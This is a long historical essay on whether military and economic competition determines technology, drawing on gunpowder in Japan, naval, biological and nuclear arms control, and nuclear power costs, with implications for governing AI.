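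Hoffman supported his argument with evidence that guns in western Europe became cheaper relative to other goods, as one would expect if gunmakers kept improving. The historian Tonio Andrade gives China more credit as an innovator, but he too found that Chinese gunnery advanced in periods of frequent war and stagnated during the long peace of the eighteenth century. This is good evidence that military competition drives military technology, though Hoffman already knew which region had won when he chose the conditions for his theory.

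In Turchin's explanation, the nomads' cavalry pushed farming societies to build large states. But in Hoffman's, the same threat slowed the development of guns because it led China to spend its money on horses. Both can be right, because competition rewards whatever works against the enemy a state faces.

Hoffman also differs from Dafoe over motives. European kings, in his account, fought largely for glory, passed the cost on to their subjects and seldom lost their thrones after losing a war. If so, many could have stayed out of the tournament and survived. A neighbour of Louis XIV who did not care about glory would still have needed an army, so competition did limit some rulers' choices, but much of that competition came from other rulers' desire for glory.

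### Japan and the gun

Japan is Dafoe's main historical example, and it is also a useful test because it met Hoffman's conditions in the sixteenth century and then stopped meeting them. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, during a long civil war between regional lords. The island's lord bought two, and Japanese smiths were soon making many copies. By 1575, when Oda Nobunaga's gunners helped him defeat the Takeda clan at Nagashino, guns had become a normal part of large armies. Japanese troops took large numbers of them to Korea in the invasions of the 1590s.

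Tokugawa Ieyasu won the decisive battle of the civil war in 1600 and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. His family destroyed its last serious rivals at Osaka in 1615. After a rebellion in 1637–38, Japan had no large war for more than two centuries. The shogunate brought the main gunsmiths under its control. It expelled the Portuguese in 1639 and allowed only one European nation, the Dutch, to trade, at Nagasaki. The gunsmiths received fewer orders, and their designs barely changed.

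The American writer Noel Perrin presented this history in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) as a deliberate return to the sword. He argued that the samurai, Japan's warrior class, disliked a weapon that allowed a peasant to kill a skilled swordsman, and that the sea protected the country while it acted on this preference. Writing in the nuclear age, he wanted to show that a society can give up a weapon.

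Historians of Japan have since corrected him on an important point. Tsukamoto Manabu, and later David Howell in a 2009 article, showed that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them to keep boar and deer off their crops. The shogunate registered these guns and restricted their use but did not get rid of them. It also expected lords to supply gunners for its armies, and gunnery schools continued to teach.

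Japan kept its guns but stopped improving them. A Japanese gunner of 1840 used much the same kind of matchlock as his ancestors, while European armies had moved on to flintlocks and then to percussion caps. Samurai taste may have contributed, but peace is enough to explain it. The Tokugawa had ended military competition at home, and no foreign power was pressing them. Japan is therefore a weak example of a society that went against what competition rewarded, and a better example of how much freedom a society has when nobody is competing with it.

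Foreign pressure on Japan returned before any foreign fleet attacked, and Japan's response was vicarious selection prompted by a real threat. Britain's defeat of China in the First Opium War (1839–42) alarmed Japanese officials. In 1841 the gunnery expert Takashima Shūhan demonstrated Western artillery and drill near Edo, now Tokyo, and the following year the shogunate relaxed its order to fire on foreign ships. The domain of Saga, which helped to guard Nagasaki, began work on casting iron cannon before the Americans came.

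US Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo in July 1853 with four warships and a letter demanding relations with Japan. The shogunate lifted its ban on building large ships that year, and when Perry returned with a bigger squadron in 1854, it signed a treaty that opened two ports. Many samurai wanted to drive the foreigners out. In 1863 the domain of Chōshū fired on Western ships, and a Western fleet destroyed its shore batteries the next year. Also in 1863, a British squadron bombarded Kagoshima, the capital of the Satsuma domain, in a dispute over the murder of an Englishman.

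Both domains then bought Western rifles and warships, and in 1868 they led the overthrow of the shogunate in the name of the Meiji emperor. The new government abolished the domains in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873. In 1876 it banned samurai from wearing swords in public and turned their hereditary stipends into bonds. Samurai in Satsuma rebelled in 1877, and the conscript army defeated them.

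This part of the story fits the theory closely. Men who had first demanded the expulsion of foreigners abolished their own class's privileges to match foreign strength. But they were also fighting the shogunate, so they would have wanted good rifles even without Perry. Foreign pressure also didn't have the same result everywhere. Siam reformed its army far less and remained independent, partly because Britain and France each preferred an independent Siam to one ruled by the other, though it had to give up a good deal of territory.

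The case also shows that a country can recover from a long delay in developing weapons. Japan's guns did not improve for two centuries, but it defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. It could catch up because foreign companies were willing to sell it weapons and no power conquered it in the meantime. Catching up would have been much harder for a country whose rivals refused to sell or attacked at once.

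### Societies that took other paths

In *No True Scotland*, Matthijs Maas argues that the history of technology should not rest only on the societies that won. He has collected cases of premodern societies whose technology developed in unexpected directions. Cahokia, for example, became a complex and dominant society in North America without writing, and Pacific islanders made navigational charts out of sticks. The title refers to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a generalisation by declaring that exceptions do not count. Maas thinks determinists do the same when they say such societies were not true technological civilisations.

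Maas considers several definitions of a technological civilisation and finds fault with each. If the test is whether a society had certain technologies, it is circular to say that all civilisations developed them. Great monuments are also a poor test. Neolithic Britons built Silbury Hill, which by one 1974 estimate took at least as large a share of their resources as the space programme then took of the United States' resources. Some monuments also don't survive. In the second century AD the Kushans built wooden towers hundreds of feet high in what is now Peshawar, but lightning set them on fire and they burned down.

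The definition that matters most for Dafoe's theory is survival against rivals. Maas grants that farming states tended to beat their pastoral neighbours. But some advanced states fell to enemies who lacked their technology, as when the Sea Peoples attacked at the end of the Bronze Age. Some societies without central bureaucracies also prospered next to empires or outlasted them. Counting only the societies that lasted assumes the conclusion, because it leaves out the advanced states that fell.

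The quantitative tests have a similar problem. Bennett's historical data include only states and nomadic confederations larger than 200,000 square kilometres, so a people that defended itself for centuries without forming a large state looks the same in the data as empty land. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* also reports that societies sometimes became smaller and simpler, although increases in complexity appear to have been more common.

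A determinist might reply that only the paths leading to the industrial revolution matter now. The economist Robert Heilbroner argued that technical change follows a clearer path under capitalism because market pressure guides it. Maas answers that scholars still disagree about whether industrialisation depended on coal, printing, a culture of improvement or something else, so they cannot say which earlier choices were dead ends. He adds that slow change can make premodern societies better test cases, because one technology's effects have time to appear before the next arrives.

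He proposes admitting a wide range of societies as evidence and then weighing each one. That is a fair way to choose a sample, but many of the cases will probably not contradict Dafoe's theory. The theory predicts that societies will diverge where competition is weak, so an unusual technology on a remote island does not count against it. Some peoples lived beside powerful empires for centuries, did without the empires' technology and kept their independence. Those cases are harder to reconcile with the theory, and its defenders need to explain them.

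### Invention or wide use?

Japan fought Russia in 1905 with battleships from British yards, which suggests that a country need not invent a technology to gain power from it. In a 2024 book, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued more generally that economic leadership passes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, wherever it was invented. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, have many uses, keep improving and work together with other inventions. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) debated the theory with Ding in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

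Ding argues that a country rises by adopting new technology widely across its economy, whereas the usual view is that it rises by dominating the most advanced industries of its day. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but on Ding's account the United States pulled ahead because its factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts across many trades. In the 1980s Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. But computers spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan never caught up. Ding attributes these differences mainly to training. A country needs large numbers of competent engineers more than it needs a few brilliant inventors, and it trains them through programs such as the evening lectures at Britain's mechanics' institutes or, later, computer science degrees.

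*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies the same reasoning to war, using electricity as its case. The first industrial dynamos date from the 1870s. Factories that merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around them, which in American manufacturing did not pay off until the 1920s. Armed forces were slow too. The British fleet had wireless telegraphy in 1900, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The United States Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because ships' captains had never had to take orders from shore and senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority at sea. The First World War helped to overcome their resistance, much as Dafoe's theory would predict.

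Electricity changed war mainly through communications, the central control of ships' guns and, in the 1940s, radar. It also raised the output of weapons factories. People who tried to foresee its military uses mostly expected death rays. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented many electrical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces cannot fully benefit from a technology like electricity without a strong civilian industry to support them. The Russian military paid for electrical research, trained scientists, was Russia's largest buyer of electricity, and jammed Japanese radio signals in 1904. But Russia had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical company, and it imported essential parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two Russian armies had only twenty-five telephones. The Germans could read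 Russian marching orders sent by radio without adequate encryption, and they took 100,000 prisoners.

To test whether Russia lagged simply because it was poor and badly run, Ding and Dafoe looked at its record with submarines, which have few uses outside war, and found it much closer to Britain's. The comparison helps, but it does not isolate the effect of electricity. Submarines ran partly on electric power, and Russia's suffered because it depended on Germany for their diesel-electric engines. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge that one case cannot establish a general rule.

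They nevertheless forecast that AI's largest military effects could take until around the 2050s to appear, if its spread began with the breakthroughs of the early 2010s and follows electricity's timetable. They noted some evidence that such delays have been getting shorter. AI may also spread faster because software can run on computers that people already own, while electricity needed new wires and motors. Armies would still have to retrain their people and reorganise, which accounted for much of the delay with electricity.

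Scholars also disagree about who benefits when a technology spreads through commerce. Daniel Drezner has argued that general-purpose technologies help laggards catch up, because private companies carry them across borders at fairly low cost. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying a dynamo is much easier than electrifying an army. Russia's experience supports them, at least over the length of one war.

In the 2025 debate, Drezner accepted that earlier scholars had paid too little attention to the spread of technology, but objected that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. Ding replied that researchers have begun to identify likely candidates early, by counting the patent fields that use a technology's vocabulary. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen made a similar objection about institutions, arguing that the theory cannot predict which country will do well if the only evidence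 that a country had the right kind of training is that the technology spread there. Ding conceded that he had not specified which kinds of training work best.

David Kang thought Japan had failed to overtake the United States for simpler reasons, above all its much smaller population. Ding answered that the challenge was real, because in the early 1990s Japan's income per person reached about 85 per cent of the American level and its total output about 71 per cent. Japan did come close, but that does not answer Kang's point. With about half as many people, Japan would have needed roughly twice the American income per person to have the larger economy, and better use of computers could hardly have achieved that.

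Drezner's most important objection for Dafoe's theory is that even far-sighted politicians have little reason to act if a country's rise begins decades before anyone can see it. Slow adoption would then weaken a country against its competitors long after the people responsible had left office. Governments that fear falling behind are more likely to react to what they can see, such as a rival's breakthrough. Ding believes American leaders have done this with AI, concentrating on keeping advanced inventions from China when the United States had a better chance of winning by using AI widely. If he is right, fear of a rival can push a government into a race without leading it to do what would make the country stronger.

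## When have rival states held back a weapon they could have built?

A few states have given up useful weapons that their enemies could still build, so fear of a rival does not always drive governments to arm. Many more states have given up weapons they hardly wanted. Restraint means that an actor able to pursue a technology decides to delay, limit or abandon it. It is evidence against Dafoe's theory only if the weapon promised a real advantage that a rival could have gained.

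In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that British and French troops tortured and killed prisoners who carried it. An ordinary bayonet did much the same job, so the decision is weak evidence about the effects of competition. Harder cases depend on how valuable a government believed the weapon would be. Nobody can measure the value of a weapon that was never built, and people easily decide afterwards that it would never have worked. The best evidence is what the government planned, tested and paid for before it stopped.

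It also matters whether a state held back alone or by agreement. A treaty that holds counts against the claim, common in arguments about AI, that rivals cannot coordinate. That claim is stronger than Dafoe's theory, which allows for coordination, so the treaty does not refute the theory. A state that gives up a valuable weapon while its rival keeps pursuing it, and comes to no harm, does count against Dafoe's theory.

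*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compared attempts to limit weapons from ancient India to the present. It concluded that whether states want to limit a weapon depends most on its military value, which they weigh against how horrible or destabilising they think it is. Even when states want a limit, it is likely to last only if the rule is clear, armed forces can follow it, each side can see what the other is doing, and few states have to agree.

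Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than poison gas, yet states have kept them and mostly stopped using gas. Gas still has some military value, because it forces enemy troops to fight in masks that make it hard to see, breathe and shoot straight. Scharre and Lamberth think armies hold back in wartime mainly because they fear the enemy will retaliate in kind. A treaty's legal status seems to have made little or no difference.

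### Battleships

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning battleships more powerful than those they had. Admirals treated these ships as the measure of naval strength, and each country's programme gave the others a reason to enlarge their own. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* argues that without an agreement, all three would have kept building until Japan ran out of money.

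Under the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, Italy and France fixed the total tonnage of their largest warships in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.75 : 1.75. They also limited the size and guns of individual ships. The totals were lower than their existing fleets, so most of the signatories scrapped large numbers of battleships, according to the U.S. Navy's history of the conference. The treaty's scrapping list for the United States, in a copy at the National Library of New Zealand, begins with fifteen older ships and thirteen that American yards had not yet finished. The treaty let the Americans complete two of the unfinished ships, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, as aircraft carriers.

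Japan accepted the smaller share partly because it could not afford a race. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the head of Japan's delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that the Americans would have to cut their fleet in return. The treaty did not provide for shipyard inspections. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that the signatories expected to observe each other's construction, which was reasonable when a battleship took years to build on an open slipway.

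Navies turned to building large cruisers, which the Washington treaty had left out, and a conference in 1927 failed to limit them. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited them and postponed nearly all new battleships until the end of 1936. But Japan's navy had long resented the ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. Britain, France and the United States agreed on new limits in 1936, with an "escalator clause" that let them build bigger ships if Japan stayed out. In 1937 Japan began the *Yamato*, the heaviest battleship ever completed.

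The five governments that signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 agreed to limit their battleships, even though they all thought them valuable and the United States could have outbuilt the others. Restraint also saved the United States a great deal of money that Congress did not want to spend. A defender of the theory that competition eventually overrides restraint can point out that the countries went back to building battleships. Fourteen years is short compared with the centuries that the theory covers, but a pause of that length in AI would be longer than OpenAI has existed.

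### Biological weapons

The United States began developing biological weapons during the Second World War. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the country would give them up and destroy its stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had shown that the weapons could be effective, when American aircraft sprayed germs that could infect animals across a wide area of ocean.

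Generals had doubts about germ weapons. Germs take days to work, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and an epidemic may not stop at the enemy's lines. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Scientists such as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson also argued to the White House that germ weapons were cheap and would help poorer countries threaten the United States. By this reasoning, a strong state benefits from discouraging everyone from developing them, even if it must give up its own programme.

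The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It did not create an inspection body. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s it hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how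 large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

Some Soviet officials assumed that Nixon's announcement was a trick and that the Americans were still working in secret. If that belief drove the programme, vicarious selection was responding to a threat that did not exist. The convention gave the Soviet government no way to correct its mistake, because neither country could inspect the other's laboratories.

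For about two decades, then, one superpower went without an effective weapon while the other built it on a huge scale, and the one that gave it up did not suffer for it. This counts against the claim that states lose out when they refuse a weapon their rivals are building. The case can fit Dafoe's conditions, because a state with thousands of nuclear warheads could do without biological weapons. But that explanation implies that a strong state can sometimes ignore its rival's advantage in a particular weapon.

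The convention still has no inspectors. Negotiations on a system of checks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, partly because it thought inspections would expose company secrets without catching cheats. The United States has since accused Russia of keeping an offensive programme, which Russia denies. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using AI for verification.

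### Nuclear weapons

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb. In late 1944, an American intelligence mission, Alsos, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. The project continued, but Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos for Britain at the end of that year because his reason for joining no longer applied. He is the only scientist known to have resigned on those grounds.

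Germany, the original competitor, had dropped out, yet work on the bomb sped up. Competition could still explain this, since the United States was at war with Japan, and Rotblat recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Hughes's idea of technological momentum explains the decision to continue at least as well. The project had by then spent most of its roughly two billion dollars, and its leaders would have found it hard to tell Congress that they had stopped just before it worked. Competition may start a programme that then continues for other reasons, so the people working on it cannot assume that it will stop when the threat ends.

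In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity. No state could veto punishment for its own cheating. The United States would hand over its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first. Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

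*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons scholars have drawn from the failure of the Baruch Plan. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe see the period as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race and influential people considered giving up a monopoly. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude more pessimistically that rivals will never consider a plan fair if it locks in one nation's lead. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its research while the Americans kept their bombs and the knowledge of how to make more. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a more equal offer would have failed, though Stalin's dislike of foreign inspectors would have been an obstacle to any plan.

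Later agreements were more limited. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance. Underground tests remained legal, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The ban reduced fallout in the air but did little to slow the development of weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would also ban underground tests, but it has never come into force. States have mostly observed it anyway, and only North Korea is known to have tested a bomb from 1999 to the end of 2025. By 1996 the United States and Russia had data from many hundreds of tests, and computer simulation could partly replace new ones. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and in October 2025 Trump said that the United States would resume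 testing.

The best evidence that states will forgo a clearly valuable weapon comes from nuclear non-proliferation. States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, according to Matthijs Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire the bomb, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear materials. South Africa went further than any other state. It built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990 and then let the inspectors verify this.

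Many of the states that held back from building nuclear weapons were protected by an ally that had them. West Germany relied on the United States, as did South Korea and Taiwan, which abandoned secret work under heavy American pressure. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea faced dangerous enemies, did not fully trust any protector, and built the bomb. This pattern fits Dafoe's theory well, since states built the bomb where the military pressure to do so was strongest.

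Protection by a nuclear ally doesn't explain every case. South Africa had no such ally, and its government gave up its bombs as the Cold War and its own rule were ending. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of those warheads, so nobody knows whether it could have used them as a deterrent, but other governments may remember the case as a warning. Force has also played a part in stopping proliferation, as when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025.

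The United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, also limited their own arsenals. New START, which came into force in 2011, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. They exchanged data, notified each other of movements and inspected each other's bases. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

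Scharre and Lamberth argued in 2022 that an agreement between two states works while both are far ahead of everyone else, and that China's growing arsenal was reducing the lead held by the United States and Russia. The same problem helped end a 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Russia secretly tested a missile that the treaty prohibited, but both sides had also complained that China was free to build as many such missiles as it liked. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

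### Missile defence

In the late 1960s both superpowers were working on missiles that could shoot down other missiles. Even though these weapons were defensive, they created a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe and lead them to build up their own forces. If the United States could stop most Soviet warheads, the Soviet Union would fear that it could no longer retaliate after an American attack, and would build more warheads to get through.

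The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites apiece, with a hundred interceptors at each site, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow. The United States finished a site in North Dakota in 1975 and closed it within months. Each side checked on the other by satellite, and in 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a location the treaty did not allow. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

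The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, but missile defence is only a partial example of rivals holding back a weapon they could have built. Each side could overwhelm the other's interceptors by adding warheads and decoys, usually for less than the defence would cost, so neither gave up much by forgoing a defence that would let missiles through. Some American leaders had more confidence in the technology, and in 1983 President Ronald Reagan began a large research programme on defences in space. The treaty did restrain that programme, because members of Congress used it to restrict what his officials could test.

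In December 2001 the United States announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left the following June. Its stated concern was long-range missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran. A few dozen interceptors could not stop a Russian attack, but they might stop a handful of North Korean missiles, so missile defense had become more useful even though the technology had not improved much. The United States placed interceptors in Alaska and California. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's response to the withdrawal. In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger system, the Golden Dome, with interceptors in space, and put its cost at about $175 billion.

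### How common is restraint?

Historians of arms control return to the same few treaties, which cannot show how often states hold back. Maas has tried to find out by looking for technologies that people delayed, limited or abandoned. He has described his list as about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more analysis. Besides the abandoned nuclear programmes, it includes nuclear-powered aircraft and "death dust", radioactive material that American, British and Soviet planners considered scattering over an enemy. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

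Maas concludes in *Paths Untaken* that restraint is imperfect but more common than one would expect if states simply pursued their interests, and more common than people at the time often expected. He thinks historians undercount it because cancelled weapons get far less attention than weapons that were used, and their records may be lost. Scholars who do find a cancelled project may assume that it could never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. Some governments did stop because the weapon was unworkable, but Maas attributes other cancellations to infighting between ministries or diplomatic bargaining, and a few to real concern about risk, treaty commitments or public opinion.

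In a comment on the essay, Gietelink Oldenziel questioned how many of the cases were restraint, because people might have dropped the technology for technical, economic or military reasons. He gave the example of the electric car, which was popular in America around 1900. Maas had attributed its decline to drivers who saw petrol cars as more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel thought weak batteries were a much more likely cause, and noted that the energy batteries store per kilogram rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone.

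The objection holds for the car and for much else on the list. Maas mentions the flying shuttle, a device for faster weaving introduced in 1733, but weavers could not have held it back before anyone had thought of it. Teller's bomb was too big for any sensible military purpose. Maas also counts a ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, but Japan never gave them up. Technical and social causes are often hard to separate, since fewer buyers mean less money for research and a cancelled technology is never improved. Some cases are therefore too ambiguous to count as evidence of restraint.

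A list of 160 cases also can't show how common restraint is without a count of how many attractive weapons states had the chance to build and how many of those they built. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a similar collection by a research group that studies the future of AI, includes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons only among plausible cases that the group has not investigated. Part of Maas's argument still holds. States have given up some weapons of undoubted value, most clearly nuclear weapons, so a military advantage does not by itself determine what a government will do.

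### What the successes had in common

States found it easiest to give up weapons of low or doubtful military value. Missile defence fitted that description while the only serious enemy was a superpower, and so did germ weapons for a country with a large nuclear arsenal. AI is different because armed forces expect a great deal from it, and Scharre and Lamberth warn that this belief may prevent agreement whether or not it is correct. They compare a promise to use no AI in war with a promise in the late nineteenth century to use no industrial technology. Limits on particular uses, such as AI in the control of nuclear weapons, are more plausible because a state could accept them and keep its other military uses of AI.

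AI also differs from all four cases in its commercial value. Battleships earned no income, so the signatories of 1922 saved money by no longer building them. A state that gave up advanced AI would lose civilian products as well as weapons. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that regulation is unlikely to stop AI from causing extremely rapid economic growth, though it notes that there are few if any past technologies of comparable value to learn from. Maas points out that many of the projects governments cancelled needed a long and uncertain period of development with nothing to sell along the way. AI companies already sell each model while they build the next.

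Restraint was also easier when rivals could see each other's weapons facilities. A navy could count battleships on the slipway and a satellite could photograph a radar, but a vat that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccine. AI falls between these cases, because a rival could find most of the data centres that train frontier models but would find it much harder to see what happens inside them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine. Scharre and Lamberth observe that a state could let inspectors in and then change its software as soon as they left.

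Cold War treaties got round this problem by banning whole classes of missiles, including those with ordinary warheads, because nobody could easily tell from a distance which ones were nuclear. States could similarly limit the number of advanced chips in a data centre, whatever their stated purpose. Such a rule would stop harmless work too. It would also have to come early, because a state can scrap a battleship in front of witnesses but cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives this as a reason for governments to act before developers build the most dangerous systems.

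Agreements have lasted best when few states could break them. Few states can build frontier AI for now, and most AI chips are in American data centres. But *The Closing Window* reports that the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast. Scharre and Lamberth write that export controls can keep a technology in few hands for a time but can also drive a country that is cut off to build its own industry. An AI agreement between the United States and China would therefore face the same problem that weakened the missile treaties, which is that third countries catch up.

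Controls on AI may have to be more effective than controls on nuclear weapons. People call nuclear non-proliferation a success although nine states have the bomb, but AI Impacts raises the possibility that a single very powerful AI system could endanger the whole world.

Finally, states gave up a weapon more readily when they had an acceptable substitute. The United States still had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones, its allies had an American guarantee instead of their own bomb, and the states that stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere could test them underground. For many uses of AI, a less powerful model is an obvious substitute. A hospital or a supply depot might manage well with a model some way behind the frontier. But a general staff that expects the best model to win wars will not accept the second best unless its rival has to do the same, much as Japan accepted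 fewer battleships because the Americans were scrapping theirs.

A secure nuclear arsenal might also serve as a substitute, but only if the new technology does not threaten the arsenal itself, as AI that could find submarines or disable command systems would. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could reassure adversaries who feared that AI was about to give it a decisive advantage and might go to war to prevent that. The paper suggests that they would need to trust American restraint only until they had caught up or gained strength in some other way.

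## When has opposition slowed a civil technology?

Governments that gave up weapons often decided to do so in secret, whereas the public can oppose a civil technology by marching, suing, voting or refusing to buy it. Nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) crops and supersonic airliners each provoked a large backlash, meaning organised public, political or regulatory opposition. In at least some rich countries, all three spread far less than their backers had planned, but they also had commercial weaknesses that might have held them back anyway. The best evidence about the effect of opposition comes from comparing places where the technology was much the same but the opposition differed.

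### Nuclear power in the United States

Analysts usually compare reactors by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night and accrued no interest. Pielke (2026) reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build and cost about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in 2010 dollars. By the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200 months, and overnight costs eventually reached nearly $11,000 per kilowatt.

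In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Plants that were under construction at the time and opened later had a median overnight cost (construction cost excluding interest) 2.8 times that of plants finished before the accident, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke attributes much of the cost increase to regulators, who applied new safety rules to half-built plants.

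However, costs had been rising for years before the accident at Three Mile Island. The Cato Institute's *Would carbon tax rejuvenate nuclear energy* reports that costs rose 190 per cent among the 48 reactors begun from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident. The energy researcher Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, notes that about 40 per cent of all reactor cancellations also came before it. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

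Koomey puts more weight on the market. American demand for electricity grew by about 7 per cent a year until the early 1970s, doubling every ten years. After the oil shocks it grew by about 3 per cent a year, a rate that doubles demand in 23 years. Utilities aim for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than peak demand requires, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30 to 41 per cent more. Interest rates reached about 20 per cent, and a 1978 law let independent companies sell power in competition with the utilities. Builders had also started some reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete, so regulators were not the only reason for expensive changes during construction.

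This is a good argument against blaming one accident, but a weaker one against blaming opposition, because opposition was well under way before 1979. In 1971 campaigners in Maryland won a lawsuit over the Calvert Cliffs plant that forced the government to revise its rules, affecting 88 reactors. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 that year to 143 in 1978. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how local activists learned regulatory law and reactor engineering to contest individual plants.

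*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) helps separate the two explanations by comparing nuclear plants with coal plants, which met far less protest in those years. In states whose politics leaned towards environmental protection, nuclear plants cost more to build, but coal plants did not. High wages or a local slump in demand should have affected both, so the difference suggests that opposition raised the cost, though the evidence is only a correlation.

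Even so, a Florida utility began building the St. Lucie-2 reactor two years before the Three Mile Island accident and finished it in six years, at about $3,100 per kilowatt. The new rules made building harder but not impossible. Opposition probably did most of its damage to plants already half-built. But weak demand better explains why no utility placed a new order for decades after 1978.

### France, Germany and the effect of Chernobyl

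France used a similar type of reactor and also had protesters. In 1977 tens of thousands of people marched on the site of the Superphénix reactor at Creys-Malville, and one man died when police fired grenades. The government built the reactor anyway. It had decided in 1974, after the first oil shock, to replace imported oil with nuclear power, and it never put the programme to a parliamentary vote. A single state company, Électricité de France, repeatedly ordered one standard design. Pielke gives typical construction times of 65 to 90 months for this series, with only modest increases in cost. By the end of the 1980s, reactors supplied about three-quarters of French electricity.

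The cost figures come from a study of 349 reactors in seven countries, which the Breakthrough Institute summarises in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. Two of the study's three authors worked at the institute, which favours nuclear power. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that the study leaves out interest and ignores problems with the French data. The data problems make France's success less certain. Including interest would, if anything, widen the contrast with the United States, because interest builds up during delays and the American plants had the longest ones.

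France's advantage did not last. Électricité de France started building a reactor of a new design at Flamanville in 2007 and connected it to the grid only in December 2024, at about four times the original budget. This happened without a backlash on the American scale. South Korea cut its costs by about half between 1972 and 1997 by repeating a standard design, and costs kept falling after the country became a democracy in 1987. A nuclear industry can therefore fail without much opposition and do well where people are free to protest.

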